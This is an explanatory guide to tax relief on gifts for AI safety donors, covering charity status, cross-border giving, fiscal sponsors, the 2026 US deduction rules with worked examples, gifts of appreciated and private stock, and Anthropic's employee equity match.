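# Tax Vehicles and Cross-Border Giving for AI Safety Donors

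## How tax relief on gifts works, and who an AI safety donor may want to fund

Most countries give tax relief on charitable gifts, either by reducing the donor's tax or by adding public money to the gift. A donor may recover two thirds of a gift or nothing, depending on who receives it. This matters to people who want to fund AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of the field's organisations are ordinary registered charities, but much of the work is done by foreign organisations, advocacy groups, individual researchers who live from grant to grant, and small teams that are not legal entities.

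The tax treatment of a gift depends on the recipient's legal status and the country where the donor is a tax resident, not on the merit of the recipient's work. PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, has ANBI status, the Dutch public-benefit status that makes gifts deductible in the Netherlands. According to PauseAI's country-by-country guide for donors, someone who pays tax in the Netherlands gets full relief on a gift to PauseAI Global. A donor in the United States, Britain or Canada gets no relief on the same gift.

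### Three forms of relief

A deduction reduces taxable income, so it saves the donor the amount of the gift times their marginal tax rate, the rate on the last slice of income. If a donor with a marginal rate of 40% makes a fully deductible gift of 1,000, their tax bill falls by 400 and they are 600 poorer. The net cost of a gift is what the donor gives up, after all tax relief, for each unit of money the recipient gets. It is 0.60 for this donor and 0.80 for one with a marginal rate of 20%. *The tax treatment of giving*, part of a 2020 survey of 39 countries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), points out that deductions therefore make giving cheaper for the wealthy under progressive income taxes. Deductions are still the most common form of tax relief on gifts, used by 22 of the 39 countries, including the United States, Germany and the Netherlands.

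A tax credit comes off the tax bill itself and is worth the same at every income level. France gives a credit of generally 66% of the gift, according to Service-Public's *Donations to associations and tax cuts* (2026), a notice on the French government's information site. A gift of €1,000 therefore cuts the donor's income tax by €660, for a net cost of €0.34 per euro given. To benefit in full, the donor needs a tax bill of at least €660, unless the state pays out the excess, as the OECD found that New Zealand does. France also has a 75% rate for organisations that feed, house or care for people in difficulty. This rate depends on the type of work, so an AI safety institute cannot qualify for it through the quality of its work.

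Under Gift Aid, Britain's main form of relief, the charity reclaims basic-rate tax on the donor's gift, which adds 25p to every £1. A gift of £1,000 becomes £1,250, so the net cost to a basic-rate taxpayer is 80p for each £1 the charity receives. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *Gift aid* gives the example of a worker who earns £12.50, pays £2.50 of tax at 20% and gives away the remaining £10. The tax authority then pays the £2.50 to the charity. People who pay tax at 40% can also claim back 20% of the topped-up amount for themselves, according to the government's guide *Tax relief when you donate to a charity*. On a gift of £1,000 they get back £250, which reduces their net cost to £750, or 60p for each £1 the charity receives.

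These are the same net costs as under a deduction, as some algebra shows. If a donor with a marginal tax rate of *t* pays *G*, the charity gets *G*/0.8. The donor reclaims (*t* − 0.2) × *G*/0.8 and so gives up *G*(1 − *t*)/0.8. Dividing what the donor gives up by what the charity gets gives a net cost of 1 − *t*, the same as under a full deduction. However, an American who deducts a gift can keep the tax saving or give it away too, while in Britain the basic-rate part goes to the charity. Net cost is therefore a better basis than the size of the cheque for comparing a £1,000 gift in one country with a $1,000 gift in the other. The break-even ratio, one divided by the net cost, is how many times better a gift without relief must be to match one with relief.

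Floors and ceilings complicate these sums. The French credit applies only to gifts up to 20% of taxable income. In the OECD's 2020 figures, Germany capped the deduction at 20% of total income and Finland gave no relief for gifts below €850. A donor who owes no tax usually gets no relief, and a British donor who signs a Gift Aid declaration without having paid enough tax may have to make up the difference. The survey found that people in Malta give cash entirely out of taxed income.

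### What a charity is, and why it must control the money

"Charity" in ordinary speech means any body that does good. For tax purposes it means an organisation that meets a list of legal conditions in the country that grants the relief. American law has four, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, set out in the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 63-252* (1963), a published ruling on gifts that end up abroad:

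- The organisation came into being in the United States or under its law.
- Its purposes are exclusively religious, charitable, scientific, literary or educational, or the prevention of cruelty to children or animals.
- No part of its net earnings goes to private shareholders or individuals.
- Attempts to influence legislation are no substantial part of what it does.

AI safety research fits most naturally under the scientific and educational purposes. An organisation that meets the conditions usually has 501(c)(3) status, named after the section of the US tax code that exempts it from tax. The most important type of 501(c)(3) for small donors is the public charity, a US organisation that is publicly supported and can receive deductible gifts.

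The British requirements are worded differently but have a similar effect. Under HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) guidance, *Applications for recognition as a charity for tax purposes*, a charity must exist for charitable purposes only, answer to a court with authority over charities, register with a charity regulator where the law requires it, and have fit and proper people in charge. It must also be a UK body. Until recently Britain extended relief to charities in the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, but the last of them lost it in April 2024. The government's reason, which the law firm Withers quotes in *Spring Budget 2023* (2023), was that after Brexit "it is right that UK taxpayer money should support UK charities". Congress introduced the American rule that an individual's gift must go to a domestic organisation much earlier, in 1938.

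Tax relief on gifts costs the state revenue, so the state wants some assurance that the money serves a public purpose. It has no practical way to inspect every payment between private people. According to the OECD, governments route relief through charities because making the charity responsible for meeting the conditions is cheaper than checking each gift. No country in its survey generally gave relief for gifts made directly to people in need. The exceptions it found were narrow, such as a Chilean law for national emergencies and a US law for the families of victims of one mass shooting.

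This arrangement only works if the charity decides how to spend the money. A charity that just passes a donation on to a person the donor chose has checked nothing. US law therefore treats such a donation as a gift to the person who ends up with it. The test, from a 1962 ruling reprinted by the publisher Tax Notes, is whether the charity has "full control of the donated funds, and discretion as to their use".

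The IRS gives more weight to the substance of an arrangement than to its wording. In *Rev. Rul. 79-81* (1979), a religious organisation asked sponsors to pay $4,000 a year while students attended its college. The commitment form stated that the trustees had sole discretion over the money. But the form also named the student who had asked for the payment, the envelopes had a space for the student's name, and $4,000 was about the cost of a year's tuition, room and board. The IRS concluded that the sponsors had meant to benefit the students, so it refused the deduction.

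The same reasoning applies to a donor who sends $5,000 to an AI safety charity on condition that it pays the money to a particular friend for six months of research. For tax purposes, this is a gift to the friend. A preference that the charity is free to ignore is treated differently. For example, PauseAI tells Americans that they can give to PauseAI US, a separate 501(c)(3), and mention in the donation message that they would like the money to support PauseAI Global. PauseAI describes this as a non-binding preference, and the donor's deduction depends on it being non-binding.

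### Five kinds of recipient

Tax relief is simpler when the charity is in the donor's own country. The Center for AI Safety, which does research and trains people for the field, is a 501(c)(3), and US donors can deduct their gifts, according to its donation page, *Help us mitigate AI risks*. For someone who pays tax in Germany, an equivalent is COAI Research, a German non-profit company that studies alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. COAI is seeking €90,000 for each of two doctoral positions in 2026, according to its *Help keep humanity in charge of AI development*.

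Some recipients can receive tax-deductible gifts from several countries because a charity in each country collects for them. Giving What We Can runs a donation platform and has a registered charity in England and Wales, a 501(c)(3) in the United States and ANBI status in the Netherlands (*Tax-deductibility of donations*). Forethought, a research group, takes gifts through that platform, so donors in all three countries can get tax relief on their gifts to it (*2025 Fundraiser*, 2025).

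Whether a charity counts as foreign depends on where the donor lives. COAI, for example, is a domestic charity for a donor in Munich but a foreign one for a donor in Boston. Most countries give no tax relief on gifts to foreign charities, as the OECD found in *The tax treatment of cross-border philanthropy*. Under its treaties with Canada, Mexico and Israel, the United States allows deductions for gifts to certain charities there, but generally only against income from those countries. A European Union member state may not refuse relief merely because the charity is in another member state. However, the donor has to prove that the charity is comparable to a domestic one, and many tax offices decide this case by case. That may be why PauseAI tells French and German donors that direct gifts to its Dutch organisation are not deductible. Donors can usually get relief by giving to a domestic charity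 that makes grants abroad, or by using a donor-advised fund, an account owned by a charity from which the donor recommends grants after taking the deduction.

Many AI safety projects begin as a few people with a plan and no legal entity that could register as a charity. One example is AISafety.info, an educational website about the risks of AI, which operates under Ashgro, a 501(c)(3) public charity that houses AI safety projects. Ashgro is a fiscal sponsor, meaning a charity that receives and controls gifts for a project that has no charitable status of its own. In a testimonial on Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, the coordinator of AISafety.info credits Ashgro with working out how to pay a team spread around the world. Research organisations sometimes sponsor projects too. Convergence Analysis, in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, offers to host outside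 teams alongside its own programmes. The sponsor is the legal recipient of the donation, so the donor gets the tax treatment that applies to gifts to the sponsor.

Tax relief is harder to get for gifts to individual researchers. A donor can send money directly to someone who has left a university post and needs eight months of living costs to finish a study of how language models represent goals. But the IRS's *Tips for tracking charitable donations* (2026) states that gifts to individuals are not deductible, and gives individual fundraising accounts as an example. In some countries the gift may also be subject to gift tax. Relief is possible when a charity chooses whom to fund. A regranting programme does this by giving a budget to a regrantor, who recommends grants on donors' behalf.

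Such early money can matter a great deal. The funding platform Manifund reports in *Regranting in 2026* (2026) that $143,000 from four people in its programme got the research group Timaeus started in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, which won a grant of $160 million. Manifund chose this example to raise money, so it is weak evidence of how the average grant turns out.

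The last kind consists of companies and advocacy groups without charitable status. For example, the Center for AI Safety's sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, promotes AI policy in Washington. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of US non-profit that is exempt from income tax but can make lobbying its main activity. Gifts to 501(c)(4) organisations are generally not deductible as charitable contributions, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. A gift of 1.00 might therefore have a net cost of, say, 0.65 if it goes to the Center for AI Safety, but 1.00 if it goes to the Action Fund.

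A donor also can't get around this by giving to the charity and asking it to lobby, because the IRS's *Publication 526, Charitable Contributions* (2025) excludes from deduction any sums that donors earmark for influencing specific legislation. A charity may still do some policy work with its general funds, and the Center for AI Safety says it advises government bodies.

Donors can easily confuse 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) status. For example, the online discussion *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* lists PauseAI US, which PauseAI describes as a 501(c)(3). The safe course is to look up the legal entity that will receive the payment.

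A donor who funds a company is usually investing, not making a gift. Some businesses build tools for testing or securing AI systems, and the *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people who start AI safety organisations, lists venture capital firms that invest in such work. An investor gets shares and may get the money back with a profit. Someone who gives a company money without investing gets no shares and no charitable deduction.

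| Recipient | Relief on a direct gift | Channel that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Charity in the donor's country | Yes, within national limits | Direct gift of cash or shares; donor-advised fund |
| Charity abroad | Usually none; possible within the EU and under a few treaties | Domestic charity that makes grants abroad; donor-advised fund |
| Project without its own legal entity | None | Gift to the project's fiscal sponsor |
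| Individual researcher | None | Regranting programme or pooled fund run by a charity |
| Company or advocacy group outside charitable status | None as a charitable gift | Gift from taxed income; for a company, usually an investment |

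## Working out what a US deduction is worth in 2026

In 2026, a $10,000 gift to a US public charity can save one donor $440 in federal income tax and another $2,160, even though both have an adjusted gross income (AGI) of $200,000. AGI is the US measure of income used to set most limits on charitable deductions. To calculate a gift's tax value, donors decide whether to itemise, subtract a floor, check the gift against an annual ceiling and multiply what remains by their marginal tax rate. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 changed several of these steps starting January 1, 2026. The calculations below cover only federal income tax because state rules differ.

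### Itemising or taking the standard deduction

Taxpayers subtract from their AGI either a fixed standard deduction or the total of their itemised deductions. For 2026 the standard deduction is $16,100 for a single person and $32,200 for a married couple filing jointly, according to the IRS (2026). Itemising saves tax only if the total is higher, and for most people it isn't. Taxpayers itemised on 9% of returns for 2023, and on 21% of returns with incomes between $100,000 and $500,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (2026).

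The largest itemised deductions besides gifts are usually mortgage interest and state and local taxes. For 2026, taxpayers can deduct up to $40,400 of state and local tax, although the cap shrinks for incomes above $505,000, to no less than $10,000. The cap was $10,000 for everyone through 2024 and will return to that in 2030, so until then more donors will save tax by itemising.

People who take the standard deduction couldn't deduct their gifts in 2025. From 2026 they can deduct up to $1,000 of gifts, or $2,000 for a couple filing jointly, on top of the standard deduction. The law firm Taft's *Charitable Giving After the OBBBA* lists the conditions. The gift must be in cash, which includes cheques and card payments but not shares, and the donor must pay it within the tax year. It must go directly to a public charity or certain government bodies. Donor-advised funds don't qualify, nor do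 supporting organisations (charities that exist to support other charities). Donors can't carry gifts above the cap forward to later years.

Donors should not count on the deduction to lower their AGI. A lower AGI would help people whose other tax breaks shrink as their AGI rises, and Taft writes that the deduction does reduce it. But in the worksheet in the IRS's *Form 1040-ES Estimated Tax for Individuals* (2026), taxpayers add the deduction to their standard deduction after they have worked out their AGI. CPA Practice Advisor agrees with the IRS.

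### The floor, the ceiling and carryforwards

Donors who itemise can deduct only the part of their gifts that exceeds 0.5% of their adjusted gross income. This floor applies to their total gifts for the year, not to each gift separately. For a donor with an adjusted gross income of $200,000, the floor is $1,000.

The ceiling for cash gifts to public charities is 60% of AGI, which the 2025 act made permanent. For shares held for more than a year it is 30%. Donors can carry any excess forward for up to five years. *Year-End Charitable Planning* (Santoro and Hellmuth, 2025) gives the example of a donor with an AGI of $500,000 who gives $400,000 in cash. The ceiling is $300,000 and the floor is $2,500, so the donor deducts $297,500 in 2026. The other $102,500 carries forward, including the $2,500 under the floor. If the donor's AGI is the same in 2027 and they make no new gifts, the floor applies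 again and they deduct $100,000.

Most donors can never deduct the amount under the floor. It carries forward only if the donor's gifts also exceed a percentage ceiling that year (The Tax Adviser, *Planning for new charitable contribution limits*). In an example from Taylor (2026), *Ask the Editor, March 20*, a donor with an AGI of $232,000 gives $14,000, deducts $12,840 and permanently loses the deduction for the other $1,160. Form 1040-ES is easy to misread on this point. It states that the amount under the floor "will be added to any charitable contribution carryover amount", which applies only to donors who have such a carryover.

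Tax lawyers disagree about whether the floor applies to carryforwards from before 2026, which matters to anyone who made a very large gift in 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025) states that it does not. Santoro and Hellmuth think it probably does, but note that the IRS may decide otherwise. Until the IRS issues guidance, it is safer to assume that the floor applies.

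### What the 35% cap limits

The new 35% cap limits the tax saved on each dollar of deductions. Some donors have misread it as lowering the limit on deductible gifts from 60% of their income to 35%. The cap affects only people in the top tax bracket, whose rate is 37%. In 2026 this bracket starts at a taxable income of $640,600 for a single person and $768,700 for a couple filing jointly.

The law produces the cap by reducing itemised deductions. Taxpayers first work out their deductions as usual, including the charitable floor and ceiling. They then reduce the total by 2/37 of either that total or the amount by which their income, before subtracting those deductions, exceeds the top-bracket threshold, whichever is smaller. For someone well inside the top bracket, every $37 of deductions becomes $35, so the saving per dollar is 37% × 35/37, or 35%, as the Congressional Research Service shows.

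Kiplinger's *3 Major Changes to the 2026 Charitable Deduction* (2026) gives the example of a top-bracket donor with an AGI of $1 million who donates $400,000. The donor can deduct all of the gift except the $5,000 under the floor. The potential tax saving is about $138,250, compared with $148,000 under the 2025 rules.

Suppose a single donor with an AGI of $1 million, who would itemise anyway, gives $100,000 in cash. In 2025 this saved 37%, or $37,000. In 2026 the floor reduces the deductible amount to $95,000, and the cap limits the saving to 35% of that, or $33,250. The floor accounts for $1,850 of the $3,750 difference, and the cap for $1,900. Santoro and Hellmuth get a slightly smaller deduction for a donor like this because they apply the 2/37 reduction to the full $100,000, when it applies only to what is left after the floor.

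### A donor who gives $10,000 a year

Most donors are not in the top bracket, and for them the standard deduction often matters more than the new rules. For example, a single donor might have an AGI of $200,000, pay $12,000 of state and local tax and have no mortgage. Without any gifts, this donor takes the standard deduction of $16,100 and has a taxable income of $183,900. That falls in the 24% bracket, which runs from $105,700 to $201,775 for single people. The table shows what the donor saves by giving $10,000, and by making three years' gifts in one year.

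| | $10,000 in one year | $30,000 in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Gift minus the $1,000 floor | $9,000 | $29,000 |
| State and local tax | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Total itemised deductions | $21,000 | $41,000 |
| Excess over the $16,100 standard deduction | $4,900 | $24,900 |
| Tax saved at 24% | $1,176 | $5,976 |

Both gifts are far below the 60% ceiling of $120,000, and both leave the donor's taxable income in the 24% bracket. The $10,000 gift still saves the donor less than 12% of its value in tax, because the first $4,100 only brings the itemised deductions up to the standard deduction, which the donor would have had anyway, and another $1,000 falls under the floor.

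The same sum works for other donors below the top bracket who itemise and stay under the ceiling. If *t* is the marginal rate, *G* the year's gifts, *O* the other itemised deductions and *S* the standard deduction, then:

tax saved = *t* × (*O* + *G* − 0.5% of AGI − the larger of *O* and *S*)

If the deduction takes the donor into a lower bracket, part of it saves tax at the lower rate.

A donor who also pays mortgage interest may have $20,000 of other deductions and would itemise without giving anything. This donor loses only the $1,000 floor, so a $10,000 gift saves 24% of $9,000, or $2,160. A married couple with the same $200,000 of income and $12,000 of state and local tax saves much less from the same gift. Their itemised deductions would come to $21,000, well below their $32,200 standard deduction. They are better off taking the standard deduction plus the new $2,000 deduction, and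 the new deduction saves them $440 at their marginal rate of 22%.

### Making several years' gifts at once

Bunching means making several years' gifts in one year and taking the standard deduction in the others. If the single donor gives $10,000 in each of three years, she saves 3 × $1,176, or $3,528. Giving the whole $30,000 in the first year saves $5,976, which is $2,448 more, because the donor loses $5,100 of deductions once instead of three times. These figures assume that the donor's income and the tax rules stay the same, although the standard deduction rises with inflation.

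Bunching saves less tax for donors who itemise every year. The donor with $20,000 of other deductions avoids the $1,000 floor twice, which saves an extra $480 over the three years.

Bunching usually works best in a year with unusually high income, such as one with a large bonus. If the single donor's AGI rises to $300,000 for one year and state and local tax stays at $12,000, the marginal rate is 35%. The floor rises to $1,500, but a $30,000 gift now saves $8,540.

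The donor needs to have the money in that year, and the charity may prefer steady income to one large payment followed by two years of nothing. Kiplinger's *Give More But Pay Less* recommends paying the bunched gifts into a donor-advised fund and spreading the grants over later years. The author works for a charity that runs such funds, but law firms that don't, such as Greenberg Traurig, suggest the same.

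A donor who bunches does not have to give everything in the first year. The single donor could give $28,000 in the first year and $1,000 in cash directly to a charity in each of the next two. The total saving would still be $5,976, because the new deduction for people who don't itemise covers the later gifts.

### Smaller gifts

A single person who takes the standard deduction and gives $1,000 a year can deduct the full amount, with no floor. This saves $240 at a marginal rate of 24%, or $120 at 12%.

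Bunching would be a mistake for a donor with an AGI of $200,000 and $12,000 of state and local tax who could give either $1,000 in each of three years or $3,000 in one. Itemised deductions in the year of the $3,000 gift would total only $14,000, so the donor would take the standard deduction and could deduct just $1,000 of the gift. The tax saving would fall from $720 to $240, or to nothing if the $3,000 went into a donor-advised fund.

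Small donors who itemise may also get no deduction. Thomson Reuters gives the example of a couple with an AGI of $200,000 who itemise and give $500. The whole gift is under their $1,000 floor, and they can't carry it forward.

For the single donor with $12,000 of state and local tax, gifts between $1,000 and $6,100 a year all save the same $240. Itemising is better only above $6,100, where each extra dollar given saves 24 cents. Someone who gives $4,000 a year to AI safety charities therefore gets no tax relief on the last $3,000, and has good reason to consider bunching or to give that $3,000 to a recipient outside the charitable system.

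The net cost and break-even ratio put all these donors on the same scale:

| Donor | Gift | Tax saved | Net cost per $1 | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couple, AGI $200,000, $12,000 of other deductions | $10,000 | $440 | $0.96 | 1.05 |
| Single, AGI $200,000, $12,000 of other deductions | $10,000 | $1,176 | $0.88 | 1.13 |
| Same donor, three years' gifts at once | $30,000 | $5,976 | $0.80 | 1.25 |
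| Single, AGI $200,000, $20,000 of other deductions | $10,000 | $2,160 | $0.78 | 1.28 |
| Single, AGI $200,000, standard deduction | $1,000 | $240 | $0.76 | 1.32 |
| Single, AGI $1 million, itemises anyway | $100,000 | $33,250 | $0.67 | 1.50 |

Donors aged 70½ or older can also have the trustee of their individual retirement account (IRA) pay a charity directly, up to a limit that was $108,000 in 2025 and rises with inflation. The payment isn't deductible, but it doesn't count as income either, so donors benefit even if they don't itemise, and the floor doesn't apply. The payment can't go to a donor-advised fund.

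### Receipts, deadlines and lost deductions

For every gift of money, the donor needs a bank record or a written statement from the charity that shows the charity's name, the date and the amount. For a gift of $250 or more, the IRS also requires the donor to have a written acknowledgment from the charity before claiming the deduction. The acknowledgment must state the amount and whether the donor received anything in return. If so, it must describe the goods or services and estimate their value. Someone who pays $300 for a fundraising dinner worth $100 has made a gift of $200.

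A gift counts for 2026 only if the donor pays it by December 31, 2026, even though the tax return is not due until 2027. A promise made in December and paid in January counts for 2027. A gift to a donor-advised fund counts for the year the money goes into the fund, even if the fund grants it later.

It can be hard to prove when a cheque was posted in the last days of the year. The IRS warns in Form 1040-ES that a postmark shows when the postal service processed an item, which may be later than the day it was posted. The warning concerns tax payments, but a donor who relies on a postmark could have the same problem. An electronic payment a week or two earlier leaves a clear bank record.

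The IRS's Tax Exempt Organization Search shows whether an organisation can receive deductible gifts. Married people who file separately should agree on whether to itemise, because if one spouse itemises, the other's standard deduction is zero.

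## Giving appreciated stock, including shares in AI companies

American donors who own shares that have risen in value can usually give them to charity more cheaply than cash. Selling the shares would trigger capital gains tax on the difference between the sale price and the cost basis (usually what the donor paid). A donor who transfers the shares to a charity owes no gains tax, and a tax-exempt charity owes none when it sells them. According to Fidelity's *Year-end strategies for charitable giving*, donors who itemise and have held the shares for more than a year can also deduct the full market value, up to 30% of AGI. Britain has its own relief for gifts of shares.

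### What a gift of stock costs

Suppose a donor bought stock for $2,000 several years ago and it is now worth $10,000. The donor itemises anyway, pays 15% tax on long-term gains and has a marginal income tax rate of 32%. To keep the sums simple, this example ignores the 0.5% floor for now.

If the donor sells the stock and keeps the money, the tax on the $8,000 gain is $1,200, which leaves $8,800. If the donor gives the stock away instead, the deduction saves $3,200 in income tax, so the gift costs $8,800 minus $3,200, or $5,600. A $10,000 cash gift saves the same $3,200 and costs $6,800. The stock gift costs $1,200 less because nobody pays the gains tax.

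Selling the stock and giving the charity what is left is worse for both the charity and the donor. The charity gets only $8,800. The donor's smaller deduction saves $2,816, so the gift costs the donor $5,984, which is $384 more than giving the stock itself.

| Way of giving | Charity receives | Donor gives up | Net cost per $1 | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $10,000 | $6,800 | $0.68 | 1.47 |
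| Sell the stock, give the proceeds | $8,800 | $5,984 | $0.68 | 1.47 |
| Transfer the stock | $10,000 | $5,600 | $0.56 | 1.79 |

If *t* is the donor's income tax rate, *g* the tax rate on gains and *b* the cost basis as a fraction of the stock's current value, then:

net cost of a stock gift = 1 − *t* − *g* × (1 − *b*)

The advantage over cash therefore depends on how much the stock has risen. If the donor had paid $9,000 for it, the gift would avoid only $150 of gains tax. If the stock has fallen below its purchase price, the donor does better to sell it, claim the loss and give the cash.

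The floor reduces the deduction by $1,250 for a donor with an AGI of $250,000 who makes no other gifts that year. This adds $400 to the cost of either gift, so the gap between them stays the same. The example also leaves out the further 3.8% tax on investment gains that donors in the 32% bracket normally owe. Including it would add $304 to the tax on a sale and lower the cost of the stock gift to $5,296.

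The saving is largest for people with high incomes who acquired their shares long ago or at a very low price. Fidelity points out that a company founder's cost basis may be effectively zero. For such a founder in the top bracket, each dollar given saves 35 cents through the deduction and avoids 23.8 cents in capital gains tax, so the net cost is about 41 cents and the break-even ratio is about 2.4.

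All these figures assume that the donor would otherwise sell the shares now. A donor who would have kept them for another twenty years avoids a tax that wasn't due until then, and one who would have left them to heirs avoids no capital gains tax, because American law generally erases the taxable gain when the owner dies.

Donors who want to keep the investment can give their shares and buy new ones. Fidelity notes that the wash-sale rules, which stop investors from claiming a loss on shares they quickly buy back, don't apply here. A donor with $10,000 in cash and $10,000 of stock bought for $2,000 could give away the stock and use the cash to buy the same stock. The donor would own as much stock as after a cash gift, but with a cost basis of $10,000 instead of $2,000.

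### Donors who don't itemise

Donors who take the standard deduction still avoid the gains tax when they give appreciated stock, and this can save them more than the new deduction for cash gifts. The married couple in the earlier example, with an AGI of $200,000, save $440 by giving $10,000 in cash. If they instead give $10,000 of stock with a cost basis of $2,000, they get no deduction but avoid $1,200 of gains tax.

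They can save more by combining the two. Giving $2,000 in cash and $8,000 of the stock saves them $440 in income tax and $960 in gains tax, or $1,400 in all.

### Shares held for a year or less

If the donor has held the shares for a year or less, the deduction usually can't exceed the cost basis. In the example, the donor could deduct only $2,000, which saves $640. But the tax on a sale would also have been higher, because short-term gains are taxed at the same rates as ordinary income. At 32%, the tax on the $8,000 gain would have been $2,560, leaving the donor with $7,440. The gift therefore costs the donor $7,440 minus $640, or $6,800.

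This is what a $10,000 cash gift costs, and the result is the same for any purchase price below the market value. For someone who itemises and would otherwise sell the shares, giving newly bought shares is therefore equivalent to giving cash. If the donor waits until they have held the shares for more than a year and the price stays the same, the cost falls to $5,600.

For restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that an employee earns over time, the one-year holding period begins when the company delivers the shares. The employee owes income tax on their value at that point, and this value becomes the cost basis, so the shares have little gain to avoid at first. For stock options, the holding period begins when the employee exercises the option by buying the shares. With incentive stock options, a type that gets favourable tax treatment, giving the shares away too early can also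 create taxable income, so donors may want to ask a tax adviser first.

### How to transfer listed shares

1. Choose which shares to give. Brokers record each purchase separately, with its date and cost. The best ones to give are those with the largest gain that the donor has held for more than a year. The instruction should identify them, or the broker may send others.
2. Ask the charity for its legal name and tax number, the name of its broker, its account number and the broker's DTC number, which identifies the broker in the US system for electronic share transfers.
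3. Instruct the donor's own broker to transfer the shares, not to sell them. Many brokers have a form for charitable gifts.
4. Tell the charity which shares to expect and how many. Transfers often arrive without the donor's name, and the charity can't thank or send a receipt to someone it can't identify.
5. Note the date the shares arrive and get the charity's written acknowledgment, which should describe the shares. Putting a value on them is the donor's job.
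6. File Form 8283, the IRS form for non-cash gifts, with the tax return if the year's deductions for such gifts exceed $500. Listed shares that the donor can freely sell go in the shorter Section A and need no appraisal, whatever they are worth.

The value of a listed share is the average of its highest and lowest prices on the day of the gift. If a stock trades between $86 and $90 that day, a gift of 100 shares is worth $8,800.

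Stock transferred electronically generally counts as given on the day it reaches the charity's account, which can be several days after the donor gives the instruction. A transfer started on December 29 may therefore count for the following year.

### When a small charity can't accept shares

Many small charities have no brokerage account, and Fidelity notes that some lack the staff to accept and sell donated stock. Donors usually get around this by giving the shares to a donor-advised fund (DAF), which sells them, and then recommending a cash grant to the charity. Some online donation platforms that are themselves charities also accept shares and pass on the cash, sometimes for a fee. If the recipient is a project with a fiscal sponsor, the sponsor may have a brokerage account.

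A donor who supports several charities can send the stock to one that accepts it and cash to the others. This gives the same tax result as splitting the stock among them.

A charity can also open its own brokerage account. The account must be in the charity's name, because shares sent to a director's personal account look like a gift to the director.

For small gifts, the paperwork may not be worth it. Giving $500 of stock with a $200 gain avoids $30 of capital gains tax at a 15% rate.

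### Private shares

Many employees of AI companies hold much of their wealth in shares that don't trade on an exchange. Giving these shares to a public charity, such as a DAF sponsor, has the same tax advantages as giving publicly traded stock. If the shares go to a private foundation instead, the donor can usually deduct only the cost basis.

An employee can give only shares they own. Unvested shares don't qualify, and companies rarely let employees transfer unexercised options. Even for shares owned outright, the company's bylaws or the employee's stock agreement may require the company's consent to a transfer or give the company the right to buy the shares first. The employee should get the company's written consent before planning the gift around a particular tax year. The recipient also has to be willing to hold an asset it may not be able to sell for years. DAF sponsors are often willing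 to do this, and Fidelity recommends them for private stock.

Because private shares have no market price, the donor has to prove what they are worth. If the deduction exceeds $5,000, the donor reports the gift in Section B of Form 8283, which the charity must sign. Above $10,000, the donor also needs an appraisal from a qualified appraiser, who signs the form too. Above $500,000, the donor must attach the full appraisal to the tax return. The appraiser can't sign the appraisal more than 60 days before the gift, and the donor must have it by the due date of the return, including extensions.

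The valuation that a private company orders to price its stock options usually doesn't meet these requirements, and the price in the latest funding round isn't enough either. Appraisers often apply a discount because private shares are hard to sell. If the discount is 20%, shares worth $100,000 at the latest round's price give a deduction of $80,000, and a donor with a marginal rate of 32% saves $6,400 less in tax than expected.

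Donors may still need an appraisal after the company lists on a stock exchange. Employees and early investors usually have to agree not to sell their shares for some months after the listing, which is called a lock-up. Shares that the owner can't freely trade don't count as publicly traded under the appraisal rule, even though they have a quoted market price.

### Shares whose sale the donor has already agreed

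A donor can't avoid the gains tax by agreeing to sell shares and then giving them away before the money arrives. If the sale is legally binding or practically certain at the time of the gift, the IRS treats the donor as having earned the gain. In the $10,000 stock example, the donor would owe the $1,200 gains tax, raising the cost of the gift from $5,600 to $6,800, the same as giving cash.

The US Tax Court applied this rule in *Estate of Hoensheid v. Commissioner* (2023). A part-owner of a family company gave shares to a DAF sponsor about two days before the sale of the company closed. The court found that the sale was virtually certain by then, so the owner owed tax on the gain. The charity kept the money, but the court also denied the owner's deduction because the person who valued the shares was not a qualified appraiser.

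Donors who expect a sale should therefore complete the gift while the sale could still fall through and the charity is free to keep the shares. The same applies to a tender offer, in which a company or investor offers to buy shares from existing holders at a set price. An employee who has already committed shares to the offer can no longer give them away untaxed, so it is safer to give the shares first and let the charity decide whether to sell.

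### How Anthropic matches employees' gifts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, lets employees pledge part of their equity to charity and adds shares of its own. In job advertisements from 2022, it offered a 3-to-1 match on up to 50% of an employee's equity grant. By early 2025, its careers page listed a 1-to-1 match on up to 25% for new staff.

People who joined under the older terms seem to have kept them. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites plan documents filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to show that in November 2026 the match was still 3-for-1 for longer-serving employees and 1-for-1 for newer ones. The caps and the reported changeover at the start of 2025 come from less formal sources, so employees should check their own agreements.

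The table compares two employees who each have a grant of 10,000 shares and pledge as much as the match covers. It uses the closing price of $87.64 on November 23, 2026.

| | Hired through 2024 | Hired from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's own shares | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Shares added by Anthropic | 15,000 | 2,500 |
| Total for charity | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Value at $87.64 | $1,752,800 | $438,200 |

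For an employee in the top bracket whose shares cost almost nothing, the net cost of giving stock is about $0.41 per dollar the charity receives before any company match, provided the deduction fits under the 30% ceiling. A 1-for-1 match lowers that to about $0.21, and a 3-for-1 match to about $0.10. The employee can deduct only their own shares, because the matching shares are a gift from the company.

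*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the match in Class N shares. These shares carry no vote except where the law requires one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that they generally convert to ordinary Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A charity should therefore be able to sell them at the Class A price once any lock-up ends.

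The employee programme is separate from the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company-owned entity to which Anthropic committed 5% of its shares in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund as a limited liability company, not a 501(c)(3).

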